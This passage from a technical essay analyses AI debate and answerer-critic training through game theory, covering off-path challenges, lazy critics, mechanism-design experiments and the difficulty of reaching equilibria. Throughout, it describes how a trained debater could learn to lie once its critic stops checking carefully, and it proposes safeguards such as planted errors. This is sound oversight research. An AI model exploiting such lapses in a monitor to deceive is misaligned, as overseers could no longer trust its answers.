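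Shah and Demski differed over what to assume instead. Shah suggested that convincing dishonest replies don't always exist. Demski thought it safer to assume that they do, since debaters can search through every possible text and people may be easy to mislead. He hoped instead that honest defeaters are easier to *find*. A model that had learned to be honest might then stay honest, because its first attempts at lying would be clumsy and would lose. It would have to learn to lie successfully in a single training step. Shah agreed that one could argue from this that debate will lead to honest models in practice.

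Spelling this out left Demski somewhat less confident in debate. The argument is now about training instead of equilibria, and Demski expected its assumptions to be hard to verify. If honest replies are easier to find only because current models are bad at searching for persuasive falsehoods, that advantage could disappear as models improve. Honest play may also provide little practice at refuting lies, because honest players in Demski's game concede as soon as they hear a good answer.

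### Right answers, reached or not

Full implementation concerns the outcome, and players can reach a right answer by saying many different things. In a debate with opposing sides, one debater has to defend the wrong answer, so false statements are a normal part of equilibrium play. Demski notes that even if researchers could detect lying inside a neural network, they couldn't simply penalise it in such a debate, because one debater has to lie. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even truthful debaters can use their choice of true arguments to pursue other aims without affecting the verdict.

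Full implementation also doesn't guarantee that the players will reach an equilibrium. Maskin describes Nash equilibrium as a prediction of how people in a mechanism will behave, and the theorems are useful to the extent that this prediction is right. The mechanism in Kartik and Tercieux's main proof shows that such theorems may provide little information about learning. Each of three or more players submits evidence and names a state, an outcome and a whole number. If they all agree and their evidence fits, the planner does what the rule prescribes for that state. A lone dissenter can change the outcome only to one that would be no better for them if the others were telling the truth. In all other cases, whoever named the highest number chooses the outcome.

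Widespread disagreement can't be an equilibrium under these rules, because some dissatisfied player could always gain by naming a higher number. The proof uses this fact to rule out the bad equilibria. But if AI models began training in disagreement, they would be rewarded for naming larger and larger numbers, and the theorem doesn't imply that they would ever come to agree on the truth.

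## Challenges that are never made: play off the equilibrium path

In the prime-counting debate, Alice gives the correct total because Bob would trace the mistake down to a single number if she lied. Since she doesn't lie, he never does this. In every recursive debate, honest play never triggers the challenges that deter lying. Game theorists say that such situations are *off the equilibrium path*, meaning that they never arise while everyone follows the equilibrium strategies.

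### A debate with two objections

Suppose Alice answers a question and Bob knows whether she is right. The debate can go four ways, and the percentages are Alice's chances of winning.

- Alice answers correctly: 90%.
- Alice answers wrongly, and Bob replies with
  - a strong objection: 10%.
  - a weak objection, which Alice meets with a false reply. Bob then
    - exposes the reply: 30%.
    - drops the matter: 100%.

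A *subgame* is a part of a game that starts at one position and is a complete game in itself. One subgame begins after Alice's wrong answer, and a smaller one begins after her false reply. *Backward induction* solves the last subgame first. There, Bob does better by exposing the false reply, which leaves Alice with 30% instead of 100%. One step earlier, a strong objection would leave her with 10%, while a weak one followed by exposure would leave her with 30%, so Bob objects strongly. Alice can foresee this, so she answers correctly.

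A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that nobody reaches. This requirement rules out threats that aren't *credible*, meaning threats a player would do better not to carry out when the time came.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium can include bad play. Suppose Alice answers correctly, and Bob plans to meet any wrong answer with a strong objection. His strategy also has to cover what he does after making a weak objection, and in that case he plans to drop the matter. That would be a blunder, but the two strategies still form a Nash equilibrium. If Alice alone deviates, she faces the strong objection. Bob can't change the outcome by deviating alone, because Alice never gives a wrong answer. The blunder would matter only if both deviated.

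Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't restrict play at positions that can be reached only if two players deviate. Where one player's deviation is enough, the other's planned response must make that deviation unprofitable, but it need not be the best response. For example, Bob could object strongly with probability q and otherwise make a weak objection and drop it. A wrong answer would then win with probability 0.1q + (1 − q), which is at most 0.9 if q is at least 1/9. Subgame perfection requires Bob to object strongly every time.

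### A critic with nothing to find

In the answerer-critic game, one in nine was also the lowest probability of careful checking that kept the answerer honest. Requiring subgame perfection doesn't raise that minimum, because the critic must choose between careful and lazy checking before it knows whether the answerer has lied. So no subgame begins after a lie, and every equilibrium with a mostly lazy critic is subgame perfect.

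*Trembling-hand* equilibrium, a different refinement, does exclude the lazy critic. It assumes that every player occasionally slips. If the answerer lies by accident with probability p, a careful critic's chance of winning is 0.9p higher than a lazy one's, so always being careful is the critic's only best response, however small p is.

For a learner, the size of p matters a great deal. If the answerer lies once in a thousand debates, being careful raises the critic's average reward by only 0.0009 per debate. A critic that is careful half the time would need about 450,000 debates before the standard error of the measured difference in reward fell to 0.0009. If careful critiques reduce the critic's reward by more than that, for example through a penalty on length, the rewards favour laziness. If the answerer never lies, the critic earns 0.1 whether or not it is careful, so nothing in its reward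 keeps it careful in more than one in nine debates. Drift or training on other tasks may push its care below that rate, and the answerer then earns more by lying than by telling the truth.

This mechanism underlies the worry Irving and colleagues raised in 2018, that debaters would forget how to defend against dishonesty and then "get beaten by dishonest fluctuations". Long recursive debates are especially vulnerable because Bob has to choose correctly at every level. In the debate about primes below 2¹⁰⁰, if Bob picks the false half 99% of the time at each level, he wins against about 37% of lies. At 90%, he wins against about one lie in 38,000.

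Human judges who have seen a long run of good answers may also start giving high marks without reading the arguments closely. They may even forgive a lie that Bob exposes. If Alice has nearly always been honest, they may take the false statement for a slip that doesn't affect her answer, and then she receives no penalty even though Bob caught the lie.

### Moore and Repullo's mechanism

Economists have studied such challenges for decades. Moore and Repullo showed in 1988 that a planner can fully implement almost any rule, including rules that lack Maskin monotonicity, by using a multi-stage game and counting only its subgame-perfect equilibria.

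In one example, a buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, but no court can find out. They want the price to be half the value.

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If the seller accepts this, the price is 35 or 10.
2. If the seller challenges the announcement, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and gets a new offer, at 75 after "high" or 25 after "low".
3. If the buyer accepts the new offer, the seller gets both the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no sale and the seller pays a fine of 25 too.

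Suppose the good is worth 70 and the buyer says "low". If the seller challenges, the buyer will accept the new offer of 25, since the good is worth more than that. The seller therefore gets 50 by challenging and 10 otherwise. The challenge leaves the buyer with 70 − 25 − 25 = 20, compared with 35 for telling the truth. After a truthful "high", the buyer would refuse to pay 75, so a challenge would cost the seller 25. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the buyer tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

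The game also has a dishonest Nash equilibrium. In it, when the good is worth 70, the seller challenges whatever the buyer says. The buyer therefore says "low" and gets 20, because he would lose 25 by telling the truth. The seller's threat to challenge the truth is empty, since carrying it out would cost the seller money, but the buyer never tells the truth, so the seller never has to carry it out.

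### Slight doubts

Subgame perfection excludes that equilibrium only if both players know the value for certain. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) prove in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* that arbitrarily small doubts can undo the result in two ways.

Truth-telling can stop being an equilibrium when each player's evidence about the value is slightly unreliable. Suppose the buyer's evidence is much better than the seller's. The seller's evidence points to a high value, but the buyer says "low". A seller who expects honesty will conclude that the buyer is right and won't challenge, so the buyer can lie safely. Similarly, an AI critic that believes the answerer is honest and better informed could discount its own evidence of a mistake and not challenge the answer.

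Doubts can also make an empty threat credible. In one equilibrium of the paper's version of the game, where the good is worth 14 or 10, the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges, expecting the buyer to refuse the new offer. A buyer who knew the good was worth 14 would accept that offer, but a buyer with slight doubts may take a challenge as a sign that the good is worth only 10, which makes refusing the better choice. Because the seller never challenges, nothing the players observe contradicts that belief. The 2012 paper proves that if a multi-stage mechanism with finitely many strategies implements a rule that lacks monotonicity, some arbitrarily small doubt gives it a bad equilibrium.

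A Bank of England working paper, *Robustness of Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2016), replies that this allows too many kinds of doubt, since people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does. That assumption alone doesn't restore truth-telling in the buyer-seller game, where the seller doesn't challenge because the buyer has better information. The reply is also less relevant to debate, where players argue about facts instead of their own preferences.

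### Tests with human players

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, had 348 students in Melbourne play the game with values of 70 and 20. Each student played 20 rounds as either a buyer or a seller, changing partners every round. Both players knew the value in ten rounds, and in the other ten each had a private signal that was right 95% of the time in some sessions and 90% in others.

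When the players knew the value, the later stages worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies about high-value goods and only 4.1% of truthful "high" announcements. After a lie, buyers accepted the new offer more than 90% of the time. Yet buyers with a high-value good lied 30.8% of the time, and still lied about 24% of the time in the last four of the ten rounds.

The researchers suspected that buyers feared being challenged for telling the truth. In a follow-up with 90 people, they asked buyers to estimate the chance of a challenge and paid them in a way that rewarded honest estimates. The table shows the average estimates for high-value goods and what a buyer would earn on average if those estimates were right.

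| | After the truth | After a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of a challenge | 9.1% | 85.0% |
| Buyers' average estimate | 30.4% | 58.7% |
| Buyer's earnings at the actual chance | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| Buyer's earnings at the estimated chance | 16.8 | 36.5 |

Buyers earned slightly more by telling the truth, but given the average buyer's beliefs, lying looked far more profitable. Most of the buyers who told the truth also expected to lose money by it, so they were probably honest more out of conscience than because of the mechanism.

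Experience did little to correct these beliefs. About 27% of buyers in the follow-up lied in each of the last ten rounds, and they told 64% of all the lies. A buyer who always lies never finds out what happens after telling the truth. Game theorists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player's beliefs fit everything that player observes but may be wrong about what would follow a different choice. Conversely, a model in training could stay honest because it has not yet discovered that the critic no longer checks.

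When the researchers removed the seller's right to challenge a "high" announcement, lying fell to 7.1% among buyers who played with known values in the second half of a session. This is good evidence that fear of unfair challenges had caused most of the lies. Unreliable signals increased lying, as the 2012 theory predicts. Buyers lied in 45.9% of cases when signals were wrong 5% of the time and in 52.2% when they were wrong 10% of the time. In a separate test, signals that were wrong 1% of the time produced about as much lying as signals wrong 5% of the time.

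Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested a related mechanism in which the seller could raise the good's value through costly effort. Buyers typically understated the value by a small amount, and sellers seldom challenged them. Sellers had good reason not to, because buyers who were challenged after lying refused the new offer about 80% of the time. These refusals cost the buyers money, and the researchers attribute them mainly to revenge for the fine. Most pairs abandoned the mechanism when they had the choice. Lowering the fines didn't fix the mechanism, and buyers then told the truth only 34.5% of the time.

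A model rewarded only for its score would have no motive for revenge, so this second failure may not carry over to AI debaters. The first seems more likely to carry over, because it requires only that the learner rarely try the alternative.

Both groups later found designs that work better. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, included the urge to retaliate in their model and used it to develop a mechanism with high rates of truth-telling. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, designed a two-stage mechanism in which players report simultaneously and which still works when they are slightly unsure of the facts. In their experiments, it produced more truth-telling than several earlier mechanisms, and people were willing to use it when they had the choice.

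### Paying one prover to inform on another

*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) designs payments that make challenges credible. In its example, a verifier wants to know whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. The first prover gets $1 if it says "no". If it says "yes", it has to submit a colouring, and a second prover either approves the colouring or names a link whose two ends match. The verifier looks only at those two points.

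| Second prover's response | First prover gets | Second prover gets |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the colouring | $2 | $1 |
| Names a real error | $0 | $2 |
| Names an error that isn't there | $2 | $0 |

The second prover gains a dollar by reporting a real error and loses a dollar by inventing one. The first prover can foresee this, so it submits a valid colouring if there is one and otherwise says "no". In a Nash equilibrium, the second prover could still plan to miss up to half of all false colourings, since a false colouring that gets through half the time earns the first prover $1 on average, the same as an honest "no". Backward induction requires the second prover to report every false colouring.

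In longer protocols, the provers can't see each other's messages. A prover at a position that should never arise might have to guess how the game got there, and a convenient guess could justify a bad move, as it did for the buyer who refused the new offer. Chen and colleagues therefore require a prover's strategy to be a best response at every unreached position, whatever the prover believes about the earlier moves. They call an equilibrium that meets this requirement a *strong sequential equilibrium*. They also exclude certain strategies that are never better than an alternative and sometimes worse. Some games have no equilibrium this strong, but a designer can choose a game that has one.

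The protocols remain very powerful despite this strictness. Chen and colleagues also set a minimum for how much a prover must lose by deviating. If that minimum shrinks only polynomially as questions get longer, the protocols can solve exactly the problems in P^NEXP, which are those a polynomial-time algorithm could solve given instant answers to questions in NEXP. The provers need unlimited computing power to reach this full range.

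A stricter equilibrium concept narrows down what fully rational provers would do, but it doesn't give a learner any more feedback. When the first prover is always honest, the second earns its $1 by approving every colouring without looking. The payments make it worthwhile to challenge a false colouring, but they don't preserve the ability to find one. If that ability declined during training until the second prover caught fewer than half of all false colourings, the first would profit from submitting them.

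### Keeping the critic in practice

One remedy is to plant errors. If a developer plants known errors in 10% of the answers, a careful critic in the answerer-critic game earns 0.09 more per debate than a lazy one. The difference would then equal its standard error after fewer than 60 debates, instead of 450,000. The more effort careful criticism takes, the more errors the developer has to plant. The developer should also leave these debates out of the answerer's training, because the answerer would otherwise learn from every planted error that the critic missed.

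Planted errors help only if they resemble the lies the answerer might come to tell. Otherwise, the critic could learn to spot the developer's style of mistake and little else. A high average catch rate isn't enough either, because an answerer that began to lie would learn to favour whichever kind of lie the critic misses most. In the answerer-critic game, the critic would have to be careful at least one time in nine with every kind of lie the answerer could produce. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover partly solves this because its lies adapt to the current verifier, but it needs problems with known answers.

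Assigning sides is another way to keep false claims appearing in training. If one debater always has to argue "yes" and the other "no", one of them is wrong on every question, and its opponent gets constant practice at refuting it. For yes-or-no questions, this would probably be the most effective way to keep debaters from forgetting how to refute lies. But it also trains a model to defend falsehoods well. Open-ended questions have no opposite side to assign, so the developer would need some other source of plausible wrong answers.

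A developer could also start some debates from positions that honest play never reaches, such as just after Alice has given a false total. Training could follow the order of backward induction, so that Bob first learns to check single numbers, then to choose between two, then to choose between larger ranges. There are far too many such positions to cover them all, and the most urgent are those that Alice could reach by lying while Bob plays as he currently does. Positions that follow Bob's own mistakes matter too, because trained models do make mistakes, even though a Nash equilibrium doesn't require him to play well there. Saved copies of Alice from earlier in training could supply realistic lies, but only of kinds that she has already tried.

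A developer who doesn't train on planted errors can still use them as a test. Against an honest answerer, a careful critic and a lazy one have the same win rate, but a few hundred planted errors would easily distinguish a critic that is careful half the time from one near the one-in-nine threshold. They would also show whether a human judge who has seen mostly good answers still reads the arguments.

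## From existence to computation: what learning-in-games theory adds

Giving a critic regular practice helps only if training is heading towards a good equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium if the players may randomize, but his proof doesn't show how to find one.

### Why the proof gives no procedure

One version of the proof defines a rule for changing any pair of mixed strategies. Each player adds some probability to every strategy that would do better than the player's current average payoff, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The new pair depends continuously on the old one, and the rule leaves a pair unchanged only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves some pair unchanged, so an equilibrium exists. Farina writes in *PPAD-completeness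 of Nash equilibria (Part I)* that no known existence proof avoids Brouwer's theorem.

Applying such a rule repeatedly need not lead to the fixed point. For numbers from 0 to 1, the rule "replace x with 1 − x" leaves only ½ unchanged, but starting from 0.3, it alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that Nash's own rule can cycle too.

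### How hard general games are

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. The standard problem in this class involves an enormous collection of one-way lines and a program that computes the next and previous points from any given point. Given the start of one line, the task is to find another start or an end. A solution must exist because a finite line has to stop somewhere, but it may be exponentially many steps away, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. If P and PPAD are different, as most theorists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in every game.

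Even approximate equilibria appear hard to compute. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews what theorists knew by late 2026. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best known polynomial-time method for two players guarantees only that neither can gain more than about 0.31 by switching strategies. Under PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that PPAD's standard problem needs roughly exponential time, no polynomial-time method can get that limit below some small fixed tolerance. The paper proves, under the same hypothesis, that for every fixed tolerance below 1 there is some number of players at which polynomial time isn't enough. A tolerance of 1 guarantees nothing, since no player could gain more than that by switching.

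In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude each released a preprint presenting a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT as a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which is better known than PPAD-ETH. Deng and colleagues explain that this doesn't directly contradict PPAD-ETH, which already allows for speedups of this size. Another OpenAI preprint reports a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. An earlier theorem had assumed that conjecture to show that, in some games with many players, it is PPAD-hard even to find strategies that leave all but a small share of the players nearly satisfied.

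All of these results concern the worst case, and a particular prover-verifier game may be easy. In the small game with proofs and blanks, for example, the complete and sound equilibrium is easy to spot. But there is no general guarantee that two models trained on arbitrary payoffs will reach an equilibrium in a reasonable time.

Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. The best payoff a player can guarantee is the solution to a linear program, so a computer can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of strategies if someone can write out the payoff table.

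*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that this exception has limits. It proves that finding even a close approximation of an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two teams of two play each other. Copies of a debater under cross-examination are in a similar position, because they share a goal but have no shared randomness hidden from their opponent to coordinate with. The paper also proves that, in zero-sum games where the payoff is a quadratic polynomial in the players' parameters, it is PPAD-complete to find a point where neither player can gain appreciably from a small gradient step. The payoff of a debate depends on the models' weights in a far more complicated way, so there is no general theoretical guarantee that training will efficiently reach even a local equilibrium.

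### Regret and average play

When both sides can list their strategies, a zero-sum game also has a solution method that looks more like training. It uses *regret*, which measures how much more a learner would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout, against the same sequence of opponents. If Alice plays a₁, …, a_T over T rounds and Bob plays b₁, …, b_T, their regrets are

R_A = max_a Σ u(a, b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t) and R_B = Σ u(a_t, b_t) − min_b Σ u(a_t, b).

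A *no-regret* learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. One such algorithm, Hedge, keeps a weight for each strategy and plays each strategy with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it multiplies each weight by e^(ηg), where g is what that strategy would have earned in the round and η is a small step size. With N strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, a suitable η keeps the regret over T rounds to at most √(T ln(N)/2).

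To see what two such learners achieve together, let ā be the mixture that picks one of Alice's T strategies at random, and b̄ the same for Bob. A fixed strategy's average payoff against Bob's whole sequence equals its payoff against b̄. So when we add the two regrets and divide by T, what the players actually earned cancels out:

max_a u(a, b̄) − min_b u(ā, b) = (R_A + R_B)/T.

The payoff u(ā, b̄) lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player can gain more than (R_A + R_B)/T by moving away from (ā, b̄). The pair is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium. Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*, credit this result to Freund and Schapire.

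If both players use Hedge, the bound on the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With 1,000 strategies each, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 138,000 rounds, and each further halving takes four times as many rounds. Reaching a tolerance of 2.4 millionths, as in the example of prover-estimator debate, would take more than two trillion rounds.

The earnings cancel only because the game is zero-sum. In other games, low regret leads to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which neither player would have done better by committing to one strategy beforehand. This can be a poor outcome. In the game with proofs and blanks, for example, a prover that always sends blanks and a verifier that always tosses a coin have no regret.

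*Swap regret* is a stricter measure of how much a learner would have gained by a policy such as "whenever I played this, play that instead". Players with low swap regret approach a correlated equilibrium, where neither gains by disobeying a private recommendation. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) gives a method that gets close to such an equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Faster convergence doesn't solve the problem of the blanks, though, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, including the one where the verifier ignores the prover.

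### Circling in matching pennies

Average play can approach equilibrium while the players' strategies never settle. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds.

Let p be Alice's probability of heads minus her probability of tails, and q the same for Bob. Alice's average payoff is pq. Gradient training moves p in proportion to q, since Alice wants to match, and moves q in proportion to −p, since Bob wants to differ. With very small steps, the point (p, q) travels around a circle. If Alice starts with 60% heads and Bob with 50%, one lap looks like this:

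| Point in the lap | Alice's chance of heads | Bob's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 50% |
| One quarter | 50% | 40% |
| Halfway | 40% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 50% | 60% |
| Average over the lap | 50% | 50% |

The players' average strategies are exactly the equilibrium, but their current strategies never get closer to it. With larger steps, they move away. If each step is 0.1 times the gradient, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step. After about 320 steps, or five laps around the equilibrium, one player is showing the same side nearly every time.

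Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) report in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that in larger games, average play may converge while play itself is periodic, divergent or formally chaotic.

The same thing can happen to honesty. When the critic in the answerer-critic game loses 0.09 for being careful, the answerer lies in 10% of debates in equilibrium. Gradient learners with small steps circle around that equilibrium. The rate of lying might swing between 1% and 19%, averaging 10% over each lap. How often the trained answerer lies then depends on when the developer stops training.

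### The average is a mixture of checkpoints

For neural networks, ā is the strategy of keeping every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and drawing one at random for each debate. The no-regret theorem applies to this mixture and does not cover the last checkpoint alone, which is what developers usually deploy.

A developer could deploy the mixture, but would have to store and serve many models. Picking one checkpoint at random and using it for every question avoids this and gives the same error rate on average, but the chosen checkpoint could be much worse than average. If the mixture answers 10% of questions wrongly, up to a fifth of the checkpoints could be wrong half the time, and the last one might be among them. Testing on questions with known answers could help to avoid a bad checkpoint, but those questions may be easier than the ones the developer needs debate for.

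### Making the last model converge

Some algorithms make the players' strategies themselves converge in zero-sum games. In the *extra-gradient* method, each player calculates where an ordinary step would take both players, then returns to the starting point and steps using the gradient at that new point. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.1, this shrinks the distance from equilibrium by about 0.5% per step, whereas ordinary steps increase it by about the same amount. *Optimistic* methods get a similar effect with less computation by using the opponent's last move to predict its next one.

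That inward pull is weak, and the calculation assumes exact gradients. Language models learn from a sample of debates, so their gradients are noisy, and the noise could easily hide an effect this small. The proof for matching pennies also relies on a payoff that is linear in each player's probabilities, but a debate's payoff is not linear in a network's weights.

Tsuchiya and colleagues combine optimism with Hedge to make average play converge at a rate of 1/T instead of 1/√T, without knowing the scale of the payoffs beforehand. Leaving constants aside, this would cut the number of rounds needed for a tolerance of 2.4 millionths from trillions to a few million. The fast rate requires both players to use the method and to see, after each round, what each of their strategies would have earned against the opponent's current mixture. But a debater in reinforcement learning sees only the rewards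 for the arguments it made. The improved rate is again for average play, so it guarantees nothing about the last checkpoint.

### No rule for every game

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player's updates depend on its own payoffs and the other players' actions, but not on the other players' payoffs. Ordinary training is uncoupled because each model's gradient uses only its own reward. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that certain kinds of uncoupled rules fail to lead to Nash equilibrium in some games.

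*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) makes an earlier impossibility result precise. With four or more players, no simple uncoupled rule, in which each player adjusts without knowing the others' payoffs, leads play to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one, even if games with ties are excluded. The same paper proves that when there are many players with few options each, some simple uncoupled rule succeeds in all but a tiny fraction of such games. Failures may therefore be rare among games in general, but this is weak evidence about debate, which has two players with an enormous number of options. In a two-player zero-sum game, the uncoupled restriction doesn't limit the players, because each can infer the other's payoffs from their own.

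Milionis and colleagues prove a more general impossibility. It covers any continuous, deterministic rule in which the players' next strategies depend only on their current ones, even if the rule uses everyone's payoffs and unlimited computing power. Their game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. A rule that drew every strategy pair smoothly onto this loop, while keeping the loop itself in place, would have to deform the set of all strategy pairs into a ring without tearing it, which is topologically impossible because the set has no holes. For some similar games, they prove that no such rule can converge even to approximate equilibria, with tolerances of up to about 0.09.

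Biggar and colleagues point out that the exact theorem covers one game with an unusual coincidence among its payoffs, and uses a demanding definition of convergence. For games without such coincidences, convergent rules exist. One is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but computing even the first step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule has this difficulty, though the question is still open. Under their conjecture, if a rule reaches equilibrium in every game and each of its steps takes only polynomial time, then P = PPAD.

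They do prove a partial result about progress scores, which are numbers that keep improving until the players reach equilibrium. An efficient rule that works for every game can't have an efficiently computable progress score unless PPAD equals a smaller complexity class, which most theorists doubt. Developers would like such a score to monitor training.

The theorem of Milionis and colleagues doesn't cover language model training, because training involves random sampling, and the optimizer and any pool of saved opponents retain information from earlier play. Hart and Mas-Colell found a random, uncoupled learning rule that does reach approximate equilibria. But the theorem still undermines the common assumption that sensible learners must end up at a Nash equilibrium.

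*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for models that adapt within a conversation, without changes to their weights. The proof assumes that a model guesses its opponent's strategy from past rounds and responds to that guess. In an infinitely repeated game, such models eventually play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium. Their initial beliefs must assign some probability to what the opponent really does, and the theorem excludes games like rock-paper-scissors. It also covers only situations that arise during play, so a critic that never encounters a lie could satisfy the theorem without being able to refute a lie.

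### Dominant strategies and slow followers

Cycles occur because the best strategy changes with the opponent. If honesty is strictly dominant, it earns more than each alternative whatever the opponent does. In the version of the answerer-critic game where the judge rejects 15% of unchallenged lies, honesty earns at least 0.05 more than lying against every critic. Starting from even odds with a step size of 0.1, Hedge gets the rate of lying below 1% within about 920 rounds, even if the critic never learns. This holds for the current model as well as for the average.

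The argument gives some support to Li and colleagues' claim that protocols with dominant strategies are more stable to train, but it depends on how large the dominant strategy's advantage is. In the earlier example of their protocol, a well-hidden lie makes Alice lose only one debate in 1,024. Hedge would then need about 47,000 rounds to reach the same result, and more if it had to estimate the payoffs from wins and losses. Even a large advantage doesn't help if the model never tries the honest strategy.

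Stackelberg solutions require more of training, because the leader can judge a commitment only by the follower's eventual response. In the game where a verifier either checks or skims, suppose the verifier commits to checking 51% of proofs, so that a prover gains only 0.02 by being careful. With a step size of 0.1, a prover using Hedge would take about 4,600 rounds to go from being careful 1% of the time to 99%. If the verifier checks 75% of proofs, the gain is 0.5 and the change takes about 180 rounds. A verifier that revises its strategy before the prover has adapted might abandon a good commitment because it seems not to work.

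### Debates too large to list

Hedge updates a weight for every strategy, and a debater's strategies include every statement it could make. A message of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so no computer could store the weights. The number of rounds would be manageable, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. About 14 million rounds would be enough for a tolerance of 0.01.

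*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list with an *oracle*, a subroutine that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the statement that would have done best against them. The oracle is not enough by itself, because a player that always gives the best response to the past is predictable, and in matching pennies an opponent that can predict the next move wins every round. With only this oracle, an efficient player can't in general avoid regret on the order of √N, which is far too large when N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

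A *smooth* oracle adds random noise to each statement's past score before choosing the highest. The opponent can no longer predict the choice, and the player's regret falls to the order of √(T log N) while the player calls the oracle only once per round. In a zero-sum debate, the average play of two such players approaches equilibrium, as it does with Hedge.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 over 100 reading-comprehension questions. Another copy judged the debates without seeing the passages. When the debaters sampled their words at random and saw slightly altered versions of the judge's scores, the judge chose the right answer more often than in debates without noise (p = 0.045 on a one-tailed test). This is weak evidence that noise helps, because they tried three kinds of noise on so few questions. The experiment also didn't update the models'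 weights, so it didn't test whether training would converge.

Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, add the assumption that each player has a small, unknown set of r good strategies, each of which earns more than any strategy outside the set, whatever the opponent does. The best response to any history is therefore always in the set. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the set and adds the best responses it encounters. Over T rounds, it achieves swap regret on the order of √(T r³ log r), and with a smooth oracle the computing time per round doesn't depend on N. But r still has to be small, because with 100 good strategies, reaching a tolerance of 0.01 would take about 46 billion rounds, ignoring constants.

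Buzaglo and colleagues suggest that the good set might consist of grammatical and relevant arguments. This seems plausible, but a persuasive lie is also grammatical and relevant, so finding the set wouldn't separate honest debaters from dishonest ones. To separate them, every honest strategy would have to do better than every dishonest one against all opponents. This condition already fails in the answerer-critic game, where lying does better than honesty against a lazy critic.

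Both papers count a call to the oracle as a single step. To answer one call, a language model would need to search all possible statements for the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In the debate about factoring, the best reply points to the range that contains a secret prime, so the oracle would have to factor the number. The smooth oracle must also act as though it had drawn separate noise for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements. Sampling words from a model adds randomness, but no one has proved that it has the same effect.

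The nearest practical substitute is to train a new debater against a pool of earlier opponents, add it to the pool and repeat. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning already use similar methods. But reinforcement learning finds only some of the good replies. If a new debater explores only the sorts of argument it already tends to make, low regret means only that none of those arguments would have done better. Average play then approaches an equilibrium of a smaller game, which may not include the honest strategy from the theorem.

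Lechner and colleagues point out that both papers also assume a fixed payoff table and a correct equilibrium answer. The debaters therefore never have to learn what the judge will accept.

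## When debaters must learn what the judge accepts

If Alice knows how the judge will react to every argument, she only has to work out a winning strategy. In training, she also has to learn what the judge accepts, and her only evidence is the judge's verdicts. Lechner and colleagues treat this as an online learning problem, in which questions arrive one at a time and the learner has to answer each before seeing the next.

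### One verdict per round

Each round of their model runs as follows:

1. A question arrives. Alice answers it with 0 or 1, and she and Bob exchange a fixed number of arguments.
2. The judge, a fixed rule, turns the question and the arguments into a verdict of 0 or 1. Alice wins if the verdict matches her answer, and otherwise Bob wins.
3. The next question arrives. Nobody tells the debaters the true answer to the last one.

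The debaters know a set of possible judges that includes the real one. The true answer to a question is the one Alice can get the real judge to announce no matter what Bob replies. The model therefore assumes that perfect play leads to the truth, which the PSPACE theorem had to prove. The question is how many wrong answers Alice gives while she is still learning to play.

In this model, Alice may give the true answer and lose because she argued for it badly, or give a false one and win because Bob missed the right reply.

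### Four possible judges

In the paper's first example, the same question comes up every round, and each debater has only two arguments, called 0 and 1. One of Alice's arguments is strong, and if she uses it, the judge announces the true answer whatever Bob says. If she uses the weak one, the judge announces whichever number Bob plays. The true answer and the strong argument can each be 0 or 1, so there are four possible judges.

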